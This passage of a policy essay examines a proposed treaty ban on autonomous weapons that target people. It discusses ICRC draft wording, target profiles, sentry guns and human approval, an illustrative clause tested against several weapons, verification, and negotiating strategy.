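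Owuamanam is more original on inequality. The United States, China and Russia accounted for just over half of the world's military spending in 2025, and a country that fights with machines risks none of its own soldiers. He compares this with the First Matabele War of 1893, in which troops with Maxim guns massacred warriors armed with spears and shields. He does not expect the imbalance to last, because more than forty countries now have armed drones, up from fewer than ten in 2010, and over 65 non-state armed groups have some drone capability. He therefore fears a period of domination followed by a free-for-all.

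The comparison with the Maxim gun doesn't account for how cheap these weapons are. Ukraine is weaker than the country that invaded it, and the best evidence of a drone selecting soldiers by itself comes from a Ukrainian manufacturer. A poor state with a powerful neighbour might see autonomous drones as protection. Still, many such states have asked for restraint. Owuamanam cites regional declarations from the Caribbean, Latin America and West Africa supporting a binding treaty, and says more than 120 states are on record in favour of one. Three months later, nearly 100 backed negotiations in Geneva.

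His legal precedent is the ban on poison. He argues that states outlawed it because nobody who uses poison can predict or contain whom it kills. That is true of a poisoned well, but the law also forbids poisoned arrows, which hit whomever the archer aims at. The argument also supports a different prohibition from the one he most wants. It would not rule out a drone that reliably attacked only enemy soldiers, which would still be an anti-personnel AWS. His case against that drone depends entirely on the argument from conscience.

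### Design, use and software

Owuamanam asks for a prohibition on any system "designed to target human beings", which would not cover an anti-vehicle weapon that an army later uses against people. The clause that the ICRC drafted in August would cover that use because it includes the words "designed or used".

A tribunal would still need evidence of what a weapon was designed for. Brochures, test reports and training data can provide some. The maker of the Kargu-2, for example, advertised that it could attack a "person". But manufacturers would become more careful about such advertising once it could incriminate them.

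In a 2024 post on the ICRC's blog, Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute drew lessons for AWS from earlier arms control talks. One was that a prohibition does not have to rest on a clearly defined class of weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, defines chemical weapons largely by their intended purpose, so it allows chlorine for treating water but bans its use in shells.

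For autonomous weapons, the rule could apply to the target profile. The same quadcopter might carry a profile for tanks one day and one for people the next, with no visible change. A ban that covered the profile would apply regardless of what the aircraft had been built for.

Software also has to recognise people in order to spare them, which makes a ban difficult. An anti-tank munition could break off its attack when it detects pedestrians near the tank, but only if engineers have trained it on images of people. Much of its code might be the same as in a weapon that targets people. The Russian developers whose accounts Anthropic blocked used a class labelled "person" for possible targets, and in another weapon the same label could mark people to avoid. So a ban has to forbid software that makes a weapon strike when it detects a person, while allowing software that makes it hold fire. An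 army might be able to turn one into the other by changing a few lines of code.

### People inside vehicles and buildings

One way to tell an anti-personnel weapon from an anti-materiel one is to ask whether it would still strike if no people were there. A munition that searches for tanks would hit an empty tank, but one that attacks pick-up trucks only when it detects people in the back would ignore an empty truck, so the people are at least part of its target. Likewise, a munition that searches a village for houses with warm bodies inside targets people, even if its maker calls it an anti-structure weapon.

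The test misclassifies weapons that target things people carry. A weapon that homes in on mobile phones would strike a phone left on a table, but an army would use it to kill the phone's owner. A target profile for rifles or helmets raises the same problem. The ICRC's clause would probably cover such weapons, because it extends to any target profile that "otherwise represents" people. A government could still dispute whether a phone represents its owner.

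Negotiators could settle this by naming objects that people wear or carry. Armies would resist, because that wording would also protect a soldier with a shoulder-fired missile, which is a military object by nature and a serious threat to aircraft. An exception for these weapons might be reasonable, but someone would then have to show that software can tell a launcher from a length of pipe.

### Closed perimeters and human approval

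A state with a fortified border might want an exception for sentry guns that cover a fenced strip. The ICRC's position paper notes that armies already use barriers to keep civilians away from some AWS. Loudspeakers can warn anyone who approaches, and a person who climbs the fence and keeps walking is probably hostile.

But such a person may be a deserter, a refugee or someone who did not understand the warning. In peacetime, the stricter human rights rules on police use of force would apply. The ICRC's clause makes no exception for fences.

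Refusing the exception would also weaken armies less than a ban on autonomous drones would, because jamming does not affect a gun that is wired to its operator. The best military argument for the exception is that attackers in a mass assault could arrive faster than operators can approve targets.

How much a ban would weaken the defence against such an assault depends on what counts as approval. A few operators could direct many guns if they may approve a whole group they can see on a screen. But if they may approve everyone who enters a sector before dawn, they are only activating an autonomous weapon. A workable rule would require operators to have current information about the particular person or group and a real opportunity to refuse. The gun would have to fire soon after approval, and only at the approved targets. No minimum decision time would suit every battle, but a treaty could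 oblige armies to limit how many guns one operator handles at once.

The same rule would still let drone crews partly overcome jamming. An operator could pick out a soldier on the video feed and let the drone complete the attack after the signal fails, since locking on to a chosen target does not make a drone an AWS. If the soldier surrenders in the last few seconds, nobody can stop the drone, but that is also true of many guided missiles.

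### A possible clause applied to four weapons

The following clause is only an illustration, and no government or organisation has proposed it:

> It is prohibited in all circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use an autonomous weapon system with a target profile that represents people or things they wear or carry. It is also prohibited to use any other autonomous weapon system for the purpose of striking people outside military vehicles, ships or aircraft. A system is not autonomous if a human chooses each target, or each visible group of targets, on the basis of current information and with time to refuse.

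| Weapon | Result under the illustrative clause |
|---|---|
| Sentry gun that fires at anyone it detects in a fenced strip | Prohibited |
| Sentry gun that fires only at targets an operator has seen and approved | Allowed |
| Anti-tank munition that searches for tanks | Allowed, although crews will die |
| The same munition with a profile for motorcycles | Prohibited if the purpose is to strike the riders |
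| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles | Allowed |
| Drone with only a tank profile in its memory | Allowed |
| The same drone with an additional profile for people | Prohibited, even if nobody ever selects that profile |

The sentry gun shows a weakness in the last sentence of the clause. If a gun normally waits for approval but has a second mode in which it fires by itself, its owner could argue that it is not autonomous because a human chooses each target when that mode is off. The clause would need to add that a weapon with an autonomous mode counts as autonomous at all times. Some existing guns would then need different software, and their owners could no longer switch them to automatic fire in an emergency.

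Whether the ban covers the motorcycle profile depends on the army's purpose. The army would say that it wanted to destroy the enemy's transport, and this might be partly true, since motorcycles do carry supplies. The ICRC's separate restriction to military objectives by nature would avoid this dispute, because an ordinary motorcycle is not such an objective, whatever the army's purpose.

The ship's gun is an easy case while it fires only at missiles. The ship's crew could also set it to fire at small boats, in case one is packed with explosives. The illustrative clause would allow this, because the profile describes a boat and the purpose is to protect the ship. But a fishing boat might match the profile, and a ban on anti-personnel weapons would not protect the people aboard, who would have to rely on the general rules of IHL or on a further limit like the ICRC's.

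An army could also keep the drones in one warehouse and the profile for people on a server elsewhere. Neither would be a prohibited weapon system until somebody combined them, which might take minutes. Negotiators could ban the profile itself, but driverless cars and rescue drones also need software that detects people. The negotiators would have to limit the ban to software developed or kept for use in a weapon, which again would require proving intent.

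### Checking compliance

An inspector could copy the software from a drone, or place heated dummies in a field and see whether the drone attacks them. Either method could expose a violation at the time, but neither would show what software the army will load later. Inspecting factories would not help much because, as the ICRC points out, autonomous weapons can be fairly cheap and easy to develop with current technology.

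Records made before launch look more useful. A treaty could require armies to log which software and target profile each drone carried, and to show the log to investigators after a suspicious strike. A log kept at the base would survive the drone's explosion. A government could forge the log, but the soldiers and engineers involved would know, and some might reveal it.

Some weapons bans have no inspectors. The protocol on blinding lasers is one, and armies seem to have had little interest in breaking it. The Biological Weapons Convention is another, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. An unverified ban on anti-personnel AWS could therefore work reasonably well among states that don't much want the weapon. It would be least reliable between enemies who each suspect the other of preparing to use it.

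### Whether insisting on the ban makes agreement harder

Supporters of a treaty may reasonably object that campaigners should accept rules on human judgement now and return to the ban later. States at the November conference could not agree even to negotiate binding rules, and a ban on weapons that target people would require more of the main military powers than anything in the GGE's report. Some doubt that even rules on human judgement are achievable. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, a response to the 2021 Human Rights Watch paper, recommended that states instead seek consensus on a practical way of categorising autonomous weapons.

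In August, the ICRC itself put starting negotiations ahead of the ban by supporting a draft that left the ban out, but negotiations did not follow. Russia and the United States oppose any binding treaty on autonomous weapons, so omitting one prohibition gave them little reason to change their minds. Drafts have left out the ban for three years, and its supporters can fairly say that this compromise has been tried.

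A specific ban might be easier to negotiate than a general treaty. It would not restrict missile defences, which armies already depend on, or anti-tank munitions, which they want to keep improving. Diplomats would need to define human control only for attacks on people, where public support for strict rules is probably strongest.

This reply is less convincing for governments between the two camps. France and Germany were open to an instrument that might be partly binding. They could accept general rules on human judgement but refuse a ban that their own armies might regret. South Korea could be even harder to persuade because of its border with North Korea. Nobody knows how many such states the ban would drive away, because they have never had to vote on it.

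The risk also depends on where the talks take place. Under the CCW's consensus rule, an ultimatum about the ban could result in no instrument at all in 2028, whereas in a separate treaty among willing states it would only reduce the number of signatures. Supporters could therefore press for the ban in Geneva without making it a condition of their agreement, and insist on it if they later negotiate a separate treaty.

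A moratorium could be a compromise. States could promise not to use anti-personnel AWS for, say, five years while they study whether any such weapon can recognise surrender. Hesitant governments would find this easier to accept than a ban because they would be free to use the weapons afterwards. But if states kept developing the weapons during the moratorium, many armies might have them ready when it expired.

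### What the ban would leave out

Another objection is that much of the danger comes from weapons the ban would not cover. Article 36, which has argued for the ban since 2019, stressed from the start that it would not be enough. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was apparently looking for propane tanks, not people. An unpredictable weapon that attacked another country's radars could start or widen a war without targeting a person.

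A ban on one class of weapon might also make the others look acceptable. An army could tell critics that the treaty approved of anti-materiel AWS because it deliberately left them alone. The treaty could state that something is not lawful merely because the treaty does not prohibit it. That would preserve the legal position, but might do little to stop the other weapons from looking acceptable politically.

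Advocates can reply that other treaties may follow a narrow one. The CCW's separate protocols suit this approach, and states banned most cluster munitions eleven years after they banned anti-personnel mines. Anti-vehicle mines are a less encouraging example. The landmine treaty left them out, and no treaty has banned them since. The CCW's parties discussed stricter rules for them for several years but ended the talks in 2006 without agreement.

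The ICRC would avoid this risk by putting all its prohibitions and limits into one instrument. But its limits on duration, area and supervision would apply to weapons that armies already own, giving those armies another reason to object. A smaller combination would include only the two paragraphs that the ICRC proposed in August, the ban on targeting people and the restriction of other AWS to military objectives by nature. Together they would have ruled out both the attack on the petrol station and the test near Bakhmut. They would not expressly prohibit unpredictable weapons, but that prohibition would mostly restate existing law.

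Even this combination would require armies to make sacrifices. An army could not send an AWS to search for civilian lorries that the enemy had borrowed to carry ammunition, even though the lorries would be lawful targets while they carried it. The army would have to find the lorries and choose each one itself, or use a different weapon.
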